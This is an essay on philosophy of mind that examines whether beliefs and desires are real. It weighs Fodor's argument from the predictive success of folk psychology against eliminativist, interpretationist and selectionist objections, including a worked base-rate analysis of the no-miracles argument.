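# Whether mental states are real: realism about beliefs, desires and other states of mind

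## What it means for a belief to be real

Realism about mental states is the view that beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states exist and help cause what people do. People appeal to these states to explain and predict one another's behaviour. Suppose two people agree by telephone to meet at an airport next Thursday, one flying in and the other driving out to meet her. On Thursday both arrive, as anyone who overheard the call could have predicted without knowing anything about their brains. The traveller wants to see her host and believes he will be there. The host believes her plane lands at three and intends to keep his word. People tend, other things being equal, to do what they believe will get them what they want. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes these statements true. Some think the host's belief is a state of his brain that helped cause him to drive to the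 airport, while others think that, strictly speaking, nobody has ever believed anything.

Explaining and predicting people in this way is called folk psychology. The word "folk" distinguishes it from scientific psychology and is not pejorative, though some philosophers do think poorly of the practice. Most of the states it uses are propositional attitudes, which are mental states that take a proposition as their object. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to one proposition. The host believes that the plane will land at three, the traveller's sister hopes that it will, and an airline clerk doubts it. The content of all three states, meaning what they are about, is that the plane will land at three.

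A belief is mistaken if its content doesn't match the world, but a desire is not. If the host believes the plane will land at three and it lands at four, his belief was false, and he ought to give it up. If fog keeps the plane on the ground, the traveller's desire to see him goes unsatisfied, but the traveller made no mistake in having it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire.

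For most of the time between the call and the meeting, neither person thinks about Thursday. The host sleeps, works and argues about other things, yet it seems right to say that the whole time he believes his guest's plane lands at three. Much of the dispute over realism concerns what lasts through those days, which may be a stored record in his head or only a readiness to behave in certain ways when the time comes.

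### The role that a belief plays

Most realists start from functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, whatever material fills that role. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide the role into input conditions (what typically causes someone to acquire or revise the belief), internal conditions (how it interacts with other mental states) and output conditions (what actions it typically causes). The host's belief fits this pattern well enough. He acquired it by hearing the traveller give her arrival time. It led him to conclude that he should leave by two, because he also believed that the drive takes an hour, and it caused him to get into the car because he wanted to meet her.

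The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states, as functionalists understand them, to hard drives. A hard drive may be made of plastic or steel and may use magnetic tape or lasers. It counts as a hard drive because of what it does for a computer, and its insides matter only because they enable it to do that. Functionalists think of pain the same way. A Martian with nothing like a human nervous system could be in pain if it were in a state that damage to its body tends to cause and that tends to cause distress and withdrawal. The idea that different materials can fill the same role is called multiple realizability.

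Realists need multiple realizability because no two brains are alike in detail. A traveller and a host can both believe that they will meet at the airport, but it would be surprising if a neuroscientist found the same arrangement of cells in each of them. If the belief required one particular arrangement, the two could probably not share it, and generalisations about people with a given belief would cover few people. Similarly, economists' generalisations about prices hold whether shoppers pay in coins or by card.

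The role of a belief is hard to state without mentioning other mental states. A host who wanted to avoid the traveller would stay at home on Thursday because he believed that her plane was landing at three. The belief alone does not determine what he does, so an account of its role has to mention desires, and an account of desires has to mention beliefs. Roderick Chisholm raised this objection in 1957 against philosophers who hoped to define belief by outward behaviour. Functionalists reply by defining all the states together, a method David Lewis worked out in 1972. They write the generalisations of folk psychology as one long statement, T(belief, desire, intention, …), in which every other word concerns perception, behaviour or causation. They then replace each mental term with a variable and assert that there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and so on such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*, …). To believe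 something is to be in the state that takes the place of *x*. The definition is not circular, because it contains no mental terms.

Functionalism specifies what a state would have to do to count as a belief. It does not establish that any internal state does it, and philosophers who disagree sharply about realism have called themselves functionalists. Mandelbaum and Ballarini trace part of the disagreement to where philosophers get their account of a belief's causal role. Those who look to psychological laws that experimenters have yet to discover tend to expect a science of belief, while those who look to common sense tend to be more sceptical about one.

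### Four things that "real" can mean

The claim that beliefs are real can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them may do little to support the others.

In the least demanding sense, beliefs are real if attributions of belief are sometimes true. It is true that the host believes the plane lands at three, and false that he believes it lands at midnight. Hardly anyone who watched him study the arrivals board would deny this, and accepting it commits one to very little about what goes on in his head. *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner 1997) separates the thesis that people have propositional attitudes from the thesis that these attitudes cause behaviour, and defends both.

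The claim that beliefs are causes is much bigger. Everyday speech seems to favour it, since we say that the host drove to the airport because he believed the traveller was coming. Donald Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, and Klempner repeats his argument. Suppose the traveller has two reasons to fly on Thursday, because she wants to see her host and to miss a family lunch. She could have both reasons but act on only one. Davidson could see no way to pick out that reason except as the one that caused her to go. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe had held that reasons justify an action or make sense of it without causing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal view was dominant by the start of the twenty-first century, but the matter is not closed. Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, thinks that ordinary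 speakers do mean their "because" causally, but concedes that there is no quick argument either way. He also thinks the speakers are wrong, so settling what they mean would still leave open whether beliefs cause anything.

Calling beliefs real can also mean that they form a natural kind, a category whose members share properties that support reliable generalisations. Gold is a typical example, because what a chemist learns from one sample holds for the next. Philosophers disagree about how much a natural kind requires. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, contrasts Richard Boyd's account, on which some mechanism must keep the shared properties together (as natural selection does for a biological species), with Muhammad Ali Khalidi's, on which robust and surprising generalisations are enough. Zawidzki thinks that belief meets Khalidi's weaker requirement. A detective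 who tricks a suspect into giving himself away has to keep track of what the suspect does and does not know, and the trick often works. Posłajko replies that cognitive scientists apply the word "belief" to what are probably several different mechanisms. Both could be right, since a category can be useful to detectives and still be too coarse for laboratory research.

The remaining claim is that facts about beliefs do not depend on an interpreter. Suppose the host drives to the airport but tells his wife on the way out that the flight will never make it through the fog. One observer says he believes the plane will land and is grumbling. Another says he believes it won't and is going out of politeness. Suppose also that both readings fit everything he does and would do. Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who both tie belief closely to interpretation, allow that in at least some cases there is no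 fact about which reading is right. Someone who thinks beliefs are independent of interpreters will say there is a fact about what he believes, even if no observer could discover it.

A thing can have some of these kinds of reality and lack others. The centre of gravity of a loaded van is an example. An engineer can truly say where it is and use that to work out how far the van can lean before it tips. If two engineers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so its location does not depend on who calculates it. Generalisations about centres of gravity are as reliable as any in mechanics. But the centre of gravity does not push or pull on anything. As Klempner notes, the matter at that point need not differ from the matter elsewhere in the object, and at the centre of gravity of a tyre there is no matter at all. Dennett likens beliefs to centres of gravity for reasons of this kind.

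Weeds are almost the opposite case. A weed is a plant that grows where somebody does not want it. It is true that the dandelions in a lawn are weeds, and a dandelion can cause things, such as a crack in a path. But it cracks the path because it has a strong root, and it would do the same in the garden of someone who loved dandelions. Nor do weeds have much biology in common, since even wheat is a weed in a bed of poppies. If a gardener decides to keep her dandelions for eating, they stop being weeds, though the plants themselves have not changed. This matters for realism about belief because, although some state of the host's brain surely helped to move his legs, it does not follow that the state did so because it was a belief.

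Money is harder to classify. Zawidzki counts it as a natural kind because it supports surprising and robust economic predictions, yet a banknote's value depends entirely on what people believe and prefer. That value depends on people collectively, so a tourist who mistakes a foreign note for a bookmark does not change it. "Depends on an interpreter" can therefore mean anything from dependence on one observer's opinion to dependence on the settled habits of a whole society, and the second sort seems to leave room for reliable generalisations. An account of belief modelled on money would still have to explain the beliefs and desires that money itself depends on.

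### Fodor's realism and its rivals

Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who became the best-known defender of realism about belief, required nearly all of this. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he set three conditions that a psychological theory must meet to endorse the propositional attitudes, which Jones, Mulaire and Stich quote in *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991). The theory must posit states that are semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false. It must hold that these states have causal powers, and that the generalisations implicit in commonsense psychology are largely true of them. The host's belief would qualify if he has a state that is true if and only if the plane lands at three, if that state helped to get him to the airport, and if it combines with his desires roughly as the person who overheard the call assumed.

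Fodor also required that a "respectable science" could recognise such states. Jones and colleagues ask why that should matter, since no science recognises comfortable chairs or legally binding sales, and nobody doubts for that reason that they exist. They answer on Fodor's behalf that beliefs, unlike chairs, are part of a causal explanation of behaviour. If no science can recognise beliefs, that explanation is false, and if beliefs explain nothing, it is hardly worth arguing over whether they exist. Jones and colleagues agree with Fodor on this. Someone who cares mainly about whether attributions of belief are true need not agree, and a good part of the later debate concerns that difference.

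Dennett (1988), an opponent of Fodor's position, states it more briefly in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* as the view that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". "Determinately" adds a point that Fodor's three conditions do not spell out, that there is a definite fact about what the host believes, whether or not there is fog. Intentional realism is the view that propositional attitudes exist, have definite contents and cause behaviour. It leaves open what form they take in the brain. Fodor had a further hypothesis about that, which Klempner thinks is false, though he remains a realist.

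His rivals part company with him at different points:

- Eliminativists deny that there are any beliefs, and expect the word to go the way of "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off.
- Interpretationists keep true attributions of belief but hold, in Curry's version, that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it.
- Dispositionalists also keep true attributions, and identify a belief with a readiness to act, react and feel in certain ways, while staying neutral, as Schwitzgebel puts it, about the underlying architecture.
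- Fictionalists keep the practice of attributing beliefs because it is useful, compare it to storytelling, and play down or deny the existence of the states themselves.

Conscious sensations seem to differ from beliefs in ways that matter here. Suppose the traveller's ears hurt as the plane comes down. Her earache has a feel, but on most accounts it is not a propositional attitude, because it has no content that could turn out to be false, as the host's belief about the landing does. She also seems to know about it differently. The host has to work out what she believes from what she said on the telephone, and people are sometimes better judges of a friend's desires than the friend is. But she does not seem to infer that her ears hurt from noticing that she keeps rubbing them. If that appearance is correct, we can accept that her earache is real whether or not it helps anyone predict what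 she will do, and an argument against the reality of beliefs might not apply to it. How far to trust the appearance is a question about introspection, on which philosophers also disagree. Klempner sets sensations aside for a related reason. Fodor had listed his itching and scratching alongside his wanting and reaching, as though the two cases had to be accepted or rejected together. She objects that an itch is a conscious state, not an attitude to a proposition, so any puzzle about how it causes scratching is a very different one.

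## The argument from success and its parallel in the philosophy of science

Whoever overheard the telephone call could say, days in advance, where two people would be on Thursday afternoon. A physicist with a complete description of both their bodies would have great trouble matching that. Fodor took successes like this as evidence that beliefs and desires exist. Posłajko, who rejects his conclusion, reduces the argument to three premises, and Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, examines it in that form:

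1. Folk psychology is extremely good at predicting behaviour.
2. Beliefs are posits of folk psychology, meaning things whose existence it assumes in order to explain what people do.
3. The posits of theories that are extremely good at prediction are real.

If all three premises are true, beliefs are real. Eliminativists usually attack the first, which can largely be settled by measuring how well people predict one another. The other two come from the philosophy of science, where philosophers have debated the third for decades.

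### Jones and his theory

The second premise can seem odd because nobody remembers inferring that other people have beliefs, the way chemists inferred that atoms exist. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made the comparison more natural by imagining a community whose members can talk about public objects and about what people do, say and tend to do, but have no words for thoughts. De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, calls them our "Rylean ancestors", after Gilbert Ryle, who explained much of our talk about the mind as talk about dispositions to behave.

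These people cannot explain how a neighbour acts intelligently without speaking, as when she looks at the sky, gets up and takes in her washing. One of them, Jones, proposes that something goes on inside her that resembles saying "It's going to rain", except that nobody can hear it. He adds that when people do speak, their speech is the last stage of a process that began with such an inner episode. Jones can now explain what silent people do and predict what they will do next. His neighbours learn to apply the theory to each other, then to themselves, and in time they can report their own thoughts without first checking their own behaviour.

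Sellars offered this to show that words for mental states could get their meaning as theoretical terms do, by naming something unobserved that explains what we observe. He did not mean it as history. Calling such a state theoretical describes how people came to know of it and doesn't make it any less real. Neptune, for example, was a theoretical planet until an astronomer saw it in 1846.

But if beliefs were introduced as part of a theory, they could also be abandoned if a better theory replaced it. Fodor and Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, both accept this. The theory commits its users to little about what goes on inside people. As De Brigard points out, for all Jones knew, the inner episodes took place in an immaterial soul. So the theory's success, if it is evidence for anything, is evidence for states that play a certain role, whatever they are made of.

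### The no-miracles argument

Premise 3 applies to theories on any subject, and scientific realists defended something very like it before Fodor used it. They hold that the unobservable entities of successful scientific theories exist roughly as those theories describe them. Hilary Putnam, then a realist, wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle, and philosophers have since called this reasoning the no-miracles argument. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) describes it as the most popular argument for scientific realism over the preceding forty years.

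Physicists predict a great range of observations with theories about electrons. Realists argue that we should expect this success if electrons exist and behave more or less as physicists think. If nothing like an electron exists, then, as Worrall puts the realists' question in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, how could the theories have got so much right? Similarly, a walker who crosses a marsh by following forty turns on a hand-drawn map could have been lucky every time, but it would be foolish to think so rather than conclude that whoever drew the map knew where the firm ground was.

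Fodor argues for the reality of beliefs and desires much as scientific realists argue for the reality of electrons. We can predict that a host will be at the airport when his guest's plane lands by attributing to him a belief about the landing time and a desire to meet the plane. If he has neither, it looks like a coincidence that he arrives when predicted, and the same kind of coincidence would recur with every kept appointment.

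Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, and they share a weakness. There are alternatives to the realist's account besides luck. Bas van Fraassen, who developed an alternative to scientific realism, observed that scientists can choose only among the explanations people have thought of. All of those explanations may be false, including the best one.

### Successful theories of things that do not exist

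In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) listed twelve theories from the history of science that were successful even though, according to current science, the central things they posited do not exist. He said that he could extend the list ad nauseam. It includes theories of the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that chemists once identified with heat) and the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel.

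The ether is Laudan's best case. Physicists used it to explain reflection, refraction, polarisation and much else. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This sounds absurd, but experimenters looked for the spot and found it. Laudan reports that James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. By contrast, the chemical atomic theory of the eighteenth century had so little success that most chemists gave it up.

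So a theory can succeed or fail whether or not the things it describes exist. The failures matter for Fodor's argument too, because if atoms could exist for all those years without making atomic theory successful, the mere existence of beliefs would not explain why folk psychology works. Much of what people assume about beliefs would also have to be right, which is one reason to take seriously Fodor's condition that commonsense generalisations be largely true.

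Philosophers have used cases like these to build a general argument called the pessimistic induction. Past scientists had successful theories that turned out to be false, so present scientists should expect the same of their own theories, which are successful in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes this as a challenge to realists' optimism about current theories. Refuting premise 3 takes only one counterexample, such as the ether, because the premise allows no exceptions. Fodor therefore has to weaken it to the claim that the posits of extremely successful theories are probably real.

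Some realists try to protect the stronger claim by restricting it to mature sciences, so that humours and crystalline spheres no longer count as counterexamples. Laudan complains that they tend to define maturity in a way that guarantees the answer they want. Whether or not he is right, the restriction doesn't help Fodor, because hardly anyone would call folk psychology a mature science. If the success of an immature theory is a poor guide to what exists, then the success of folk psychology is weak evidence that beliefs and desires exist.

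### Whether success needs the realist's explanation

Van Fraassen denied in 1980 that the success of science is surprising. He compared it to a mouse running from a cat. A Darwinian can explain why the mouse runs without saying that it correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. Species that failed to cope with their enemies died out, so the surviving mice are ones that run. In the same way, scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the theories they have kept predict well.

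The explanation extends easily to folk psychology. People who were bad at predicting what their neighbours would do had good reason to copy someone better at it. After enough generations, we would expect people to have a method that works, whether or not beliefs and desires are real.

Selection is only part of the explanation, though. An audition explains why everyone in a choir can sing in tune, but it doesn't explain how any one singer does it. Van Fraassen can add that the surviving theories are the ones that capture real regularities, and he sees no need to explain those regularities by appealing to unobservable things. A realist about belief will still want to know what makes the host so regular. Van Fraassen's argument damages Putnam's claim that realism is the only alternative to a miracle, but it doesn't provide another explanation of how the host gets to the airport.

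K. Brad Wray has a different version, in which scientists' interests, goals and preferences explain which theories they select. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* objects that science would then resemble art, where tastes change quickly and radically. The objection has some force for folk psychology too. People have for a very long time explained one another's actions by what they want and think, which would be strange if the practice lasted only because they liked it.

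Van Fraassen's view of science, constructive empiricism, drops the inference from a theory's success to its truth. He thinks scientists aim for empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. As *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* notes, a theory can be empirically adequate and still be false, although any true theory must be empirically adequate.

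De Brigard uses this to argue that Fodor and Churchland share a premise that neither of them had to accept. Fodor infers from the success of folk psychology that it is true and that beliefs exist, while Churchland infers from its failure that it is false and that they don't. Churchland needs the stronger premise that a theory is successful if and only if it is true, since otherwise a true theory could predict nothing because nobody knows how to apply it. The poor record of early atomic theory suggests that this premise is false. If we say instead that a successful theory is accurate about the things for which we have good evidence, we can agree that folk psychology works and remain undecided about what causes the behaviour.

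Van Fraassen limits good evidence to what people can observe unaided. De Brigard finds that too narrow and borrows a broader test from the philosopher Jody Azzouni. We have "thick epistemic access" to a thing if our method of detecting it works largely independently of the theory in question, can be improved, and lets us follow the thing through space and time, and if the thing's properties help to explain why it appears to us as it does. A microscope gives us this sort of access to bacteria. De Brigard asks Fodor to show that we have comparable access to sentence-like representations in the brain, and would otherwise suspend judgement.

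That seems fair to ask of Fodor, whose hypothesis is about the form beliefs take in the brain. The test is harder to apply to someone who says only that the host is in some state that plays the role of a belief. It may also be too strict. Geneticists believed in genes based on breeding experiments for decades before anyone could isolate one, and that seems reasonable.

### How much success is worth

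Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the no-miracles argument doesn't show even that a successful theory is probably true. He called it "fallacious, thoroughly fallacious", because it neglects the base rate, which is how common true theories were to begin with. The same objection applies if Fodor claims only that success makes the reality of beliefs probable.

The same mistake is easy to make about medical tests. Suppose a test gives the right result for 95% of the people who have a disease and for 95% of those who don't, and someone tests positive. According to *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, people in psychological studies most often put her chance of being ill at 95%, which is correct only if half the population has the disease. If one person in a thousand has it, the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones, and her chance of being ill is below 2%.

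Now put posits in place of patients and success in place of a positive result. Bayes's theorem gives the probability that a posit is real, given that its theory succeeds:

P(real | success) = P(success | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(success | real) × P(real) + P(success | unreal) × P(unreal)]

Suppose that 5% of candidate posits are real, and that a theory succeeds with probability 0.9 if its posit is real and 0.1 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are real, and 45 of those belong to successful theories. Of the 950 unreal candidates, 95 also belong to successful theories. So only 45 of the 140 successful theories, or about 32%, have a real posit. Success has multiplied the odds that a posit is real by nine, but the posit is still more likely to be unreal. If half the candidates were real, the same calculation would give 90%. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* also works through a case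 where the starting probability is one in a thousand and the probabilities of success are 0.95 for real posits and 0.05 for unreal ones, which gives about 1.9%.

Nobody knows what prior probability to assign to the claim that beliefs exist. Stathis Psillos, who defends the no-miracles argument against Howson, concedes that realists can't easily supply a prior probability for scientific theories either.

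A realist might reply that folk psychology has had millions of successes and that we have counted only one. The others add much less than their number suggests, unless they are of very different kinds, because they are not independent of one another. If they were, a second success would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the probability of the 5% posit from 32% to 81%, and a third would raise it to 97%. But an astronomer whose crystalline spheres gave the right position for Mars on Monday could expect them to do so on Tuesday, because whatever made the false theory work the first time was still there.

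Other replies question the comparison with disease. *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, objects that the charge assumes we draw a theory at random from a population of theories. We don't come to folk psychology that way, because we already know a good deal about it, and what we know should affect how probable we take it to be at the outset.

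Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that Howson had reconstructed only a limited part of the argument. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström 2025) takes up their reply. Howson's version leaves out how often theories in the same field succeed, and that frequency limits what the base rate can be. With the likelihoods above, a 5% base rate implies that 14% of theories succeed. If we found that 70% of the theories in some field succeeded, we could infer a base rate of 75%, and a successful theory's posit would then have a 96% chance of being real. This could rescue the argument for a branch of physics that has produced many theories. It is harder to see how it would help with beliefs, since there is no comparable series of folk psychologies to count.

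Magnus and Callender (2004) argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that the opposing argument, the pessimistic induction, rests on the same fallacy. Laudan lists twelve successful theories with unreal posits, but we can't tell whether twelve is a lot without some idea of how many theories there were and how many had real posits. They connect this point to a distinction between wholesale arguments, about scientific theories in general, and retail arguments, about particular cases, and hope the distinction will help separate profitable debates about realism from unprofitable ones.

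For beliefs, the retail question is what else could produce this particular success. The answer affects the 0.1 in the calculation, which is the probability of that success if beliefs don't exist. If people would be almost as predictable without beliefs as with them, that figure should be much higher. If it were 0.9, success would be equally likely either way, so it would be no evidence for beliefs.

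### Crediting only the parts that work

The realists' most influential answer to Laudan was selective realism. Philip Kitcher, in 1993, and Psillos, in 1999, argued that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that produce the success. Fresnel's bright spot illustrates this. Every point on the rim of the disc is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend round the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. This reasoning requires light to be a wave and waves to add up, but it doesn't depend on what the ether is made of or, as it turned out, on whether there is one.

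Laudan anticipated this reply and thought that it would undermine the realists' own position. Realists want evidence for a theory to support its deepest claims about unobservable things, but if a test may bear on only some of the theory's claims, the deepest ones may be untested. The reply may also rely on hindsight. Fresnel's contemporaries thought that a wave needed a medium, so they can hardly have regarded the ether as irrelevant to his theory's success.

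Horowitz uses selective realism against the success argument. When we say that the host believes the plane lands at three, we ascribe to him an attitude (belief rather than hope), a content and, along with the content, a logical structure. Horowitz thinks the structure explains the success. The host reasons that if the plane lands at three, he should leave by two; the plane lands at three; so he should leave by two. The form is "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and a machine that rearranged marks according to their shapes could go through the same steps whatever P and Q were about. If states with that structure are enough to explain the success, we have no reason to suppose that they also have contents. Horowitz goes further and believes that nothing has content.

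He still thinks the success argument gives good reason to accept that people have inner states that cause their behaviour, and that these states have logical structure. A purely physical description would miss too much. For example, people stop a cab by raising an arm, whistling or stepping into the road, and these movements form a pattern even though they share no physical description.

But we can't predict where the host will go from structure alone. Suppose his neighbour is meeting a ferry at three and has an hour's drive to the harbour. Her reasoning has the same form as his. An observer who knew only the form could predict that each of them would do whatever Q stands for, but not which way either would turn at the end of the road. The person who overheard the telephone call could predict the host's turn because she knew his belief was about a plane. By the selective realist's rule, content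 was active in that prediction and should get some of the credit.

Horowitz could answer that the marks in the host's head have causal connections to the outside world. One mark responds to signs for the airport and helps to steer him there, while the corresponding mark in his neighbour's head responds to signs for the harbour. These connections could then explain where each man goes without mentioning content. But the host could also get to the airport by train or by following a taxi, and if the road were closed he would take an unfamiliar diversion. All these routes lead to the airport, much as arm-waving and whistling are both ways of getting a cab. Many philosophers would say that a mark connected to the airport in so many ways is about the airport. Horowitz need not agree, but he now has to assume causal connections as well as logical structure.

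Posłajko accepts the selective principle. He also grants that inner states cause behaviour and that they might turn out to have some kind of syntax, which he regards as an empirical question. But he doubts that the syntax would match the structure of the beliefs we attribute. He thinks the grammar of everyday belief reports would mirror the workings of the brain only if there were something like a pre-established harmony between them, and he would want an extraordinary amount of evidence before believing in one. A system can infer Q from P without containing separate parts for "if", P and Q, so the success of the inference doesn't show that the parts are there.

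### Where beliefs and electrons differ

Genes are a flattering comparison for beliefs. Gregor Mendel also posited something unseen to explain what people could observe, but he could make numerical predictions. His theory predicted that crossing two hybrid pea plants would produce about three offspring with the dominant trait for every one without it. It also predicted that crossing a hybrid with a plant that showed the recessive trait would produce about half the offspring with each trait, and his experiments confirmed this.

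Folk psychology has nothing so exact. In an example of De Brigard's, a friend agrees to meet at school at three but forgets and doesn't come. De Brigard treats forgetting as a breach of an unstated "other things being equal" clause, and defends such clauses on the grounds that most sciences, including neuroscience, rely on them. They do, but some clauses have to allow for more exceptions than others. Posłajko borrows a case from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which a man who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or may happily plunge in, depending on whether he likes cold water. Since either response fits the belief, his behaviour does little to test whether he holds it.

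Still, vague generalisations sometimes give precise predictions. The eavesdropper picked the right place out of all those where the host could have been at three on Thursday. A sceptic will say that she only had to assume that people go where they say they will, which requires no theory of belief. But that rule would fail if the host had been joking or if the traveller rang back to cancel, and to know when it fails she would have to consider what both of them believed and wanted.

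Another difference is that folk psychology rarely makes novel predictions. People apply it to new cases every day, but it seldom leads them to expect a kind of behaviour that nobody has seen before, in the way that Fresnel's theory led physicists to expect a bright spot. Some scientific realists answer Laudan by counting only novel predictions as success that needs explaining. Applied to beliefs, this standard would exclude most of the evidence that Fodor relied on. Even novel predictions don't guarantee that the things a theory posits exist, since Fresnel's theory posited the ether.

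It is also doubtful that people use a theory to predict each other. Posłajko says that philosophers no longer generally accept that they do, and that those who still compare folk psychology to science are more likely to compare it to a model. Following Dennett, he distinguishes the craft of predicting people from the doctrine we recite when asked how we do it. We could be good at the craft even if the doctrine is wrong, just as a cyclist can ride well with a mistaken idea of what keeps her upright. Horowitz thinks this is beside the point, because people do succeed by ascribing beliefs, and the question is whether we can conclude from that success that beliefs exist, whatever we think about theories.

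His reply works only if the success comes from ascribing beliefs. Posłajko cites anthropological work, which Annemarie Kalis used against his own position, on communities whose members don't seem to explain one another by inner causes and who get along perfectly well. If they predict each other as successfully as anyone else does, Fodor's argument is less attractive. It still has some appeal, because people can have states that nobody around them has thought of, just as they had genes before Mendel. But a realist would then have to find evidence for beliefs in how people behave rather than in the popularity of a method for predicting them.

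Finally, unlike electrons, people respond to what others expect of them. The host gave the traveller his word, he would be embarrassed to break it, and she would hold it against him for years. People make themselves predictable and press others to be predictable too, so we create some of the success that Fodor wanted to explain. If a town fined people for missing appointments, they would keep more of them, whatever was in their heads. But the obvious explanation of why the fine kept the host to his word would be that he believed he would have to pay it.

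## How well everyday psychology predicts behaviour

The success argument starts from the claim that folk psychology is extremely good at predicting behaviour. Almost everyone, even Churchland, accepts that people predict one another rather well. Philosophers disagree about how good the predictions are when failures are included, and about whether beliefs and desires explain the successes.

### Fodor's case

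Fodor argues that everyday psychology predicts behaviour well in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, which Bermúdez reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). "Commonsense psychology works so well it disappears", he writes. We remember when a friend lets us down, because the failure is public and often painful, but we don't notice the hundreds of times a week when people do what we expected. The method works on complete strangers and outside the laboratory, where the person predicting can't control anything. Fodor thinks it is more reliable than weather forecasting, though he admits that he can't put a figure on its accuracy.

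Fodor's main example is an inference that turns out to be mistaken. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia finds that Lysander has left her alone in a wood at night, and concludes that Demetrius has murdered him. She reasons that Lysander loves her and wouldn't willingly leave her among wild animals, so something has happened to him. Demetrius wants her for himself and believes that Lysander is in his way, and people generally try to get what they want. She doesn't use a rule that rivals in love kill each other, and no such rule is even roughly true. Fodor is impressed by how her assumptions work together. Most of them connect one unobserved state with another, and they imply something about behaviour only in combination, as the principles of a developed science do. The saying "Red sky at night, sailor's delight", by contrast, connects one observable thing directly with another, which may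 be why folk weather forecasting is so poor.

Hermia is wrong because a fairy has interfered. Fodor's point is that the audience follows her reasoning anyway, but the example also shows that a false explanation of this kind can be as convincing as a true one. If Lysander had never turned up, she would have gone on thinking she understood what had happened.

Fodor also defends the "other things being equal" clauses against the complaint that they make folk psychology empty. The complaint is that if someone who says he will be at the airport intends to be there unless he doesn't, no observation could count against the generalisation. Fodor compares the geological claim that a meandering river erodes its outer bank. This fails if the river freezes or somebody builds a dam, yet nobody thinks the claim is empty. Geologists couldn't list all the exceptions in geological terms, because dams aren't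 a geological category. Similarly, a man may stop recognising familiar objects because of a stroke, and we would need neurology to explain why. Fodor thinks the generalisations of every science except basic physics have exceptions like these. This seems a good answer to the complaint, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are.

Fodor's last argument is that we have nothing to use instead of everyday psychology. A burnt child avoids the fire, but avoiding a fire isn't one particular movement, and neither is stopping a cab. He thought even "word" was a psychological category, because no acoustic property is common to all utterances of a word and absent from everything else. He added that this was why nobody could build a typewriter that took dictation. Engineers have since built such machines, so a machine can evidently sort sounds into words without anyone first stating what the sounds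 have in common.

### Churchland's complaints

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) says the average person predicts others with a "success that is remarkable". But he thinks philosophers who stop there are ignoring everything folk psychology fails to explain. His examples include mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, memory, differences in intelligence and the ability to catch a ball on the run. He thinks learning is especially hard for it to explain. Folk psychology treats learning as a matter of acquiring and storing beliefs, but infants also have to learn how to do this, and they can't learn it by acquiring and storing beliefs.

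Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that we can't decide in advance what a theory ought to explain. People once expected theories of light to account for facts about the eye, and this held optics back. Lavoisier's early critics complained that his chemistry didn't explain why metals are shiny. The explanation of why people act may likewise be quite separate from the explanation of why they sleep. De Brigard similarly argues that people introduced mental terms to make sense of what persons do, so it is unfair to fault those terms for explaining poorly what goes on inside the brain.

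Horgan and Woodward also point out that psychologists have detailed theories of perception, memory and learning that use concepts recognisably like belief and desire. This supports folk psychology less than it might, because a model of memory can include a folk-psychological concept but owe its success to its other parts, and because psychologists have since had trouble repeating many of their field's experiments.

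If we are asking only about prediction, we can set aside most of Churchland's list, since someone can know where a friend will be on Thursday without knowing why she sleeps. I would not set aside mental illness so quickly, because it affects what people do. When someone is in the middle of a psychotic episode, his family badly needs to anticipate what he will do, but their usual ways of doing so may no longer work.

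Churchland also complains that folk psychology has stagnated. He says the Greeks used essentially the same one, and we are scarcely better than Sophocles at explaining people with it. It is also applied to fewer things, since people once explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Horgan and Woodward suggest that folk psychology has changed. They conjecture that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries probably relied more on fixed character traits, as Jane Austen does, while later Europeans appeal more to circumstances and unconscious motives. But evidence from a few novels doesn't show that anyone's predictions improved.

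They are more convincing when they question the standard. Someone who wants to know why her brother is late applies generalisations she already has to a particular case, as a detective does, rather than trying to discover new laws of behaviour. People have judged for thousands of years that camels die for lack of water and that a rock can shatter a pot, and nobody thinks these judgements are suspect because they haven't progressed. Churchland could answer that folk psychology leaves far more puzzles than these judgements do, but that adds little to his list of things it doesn't explain.

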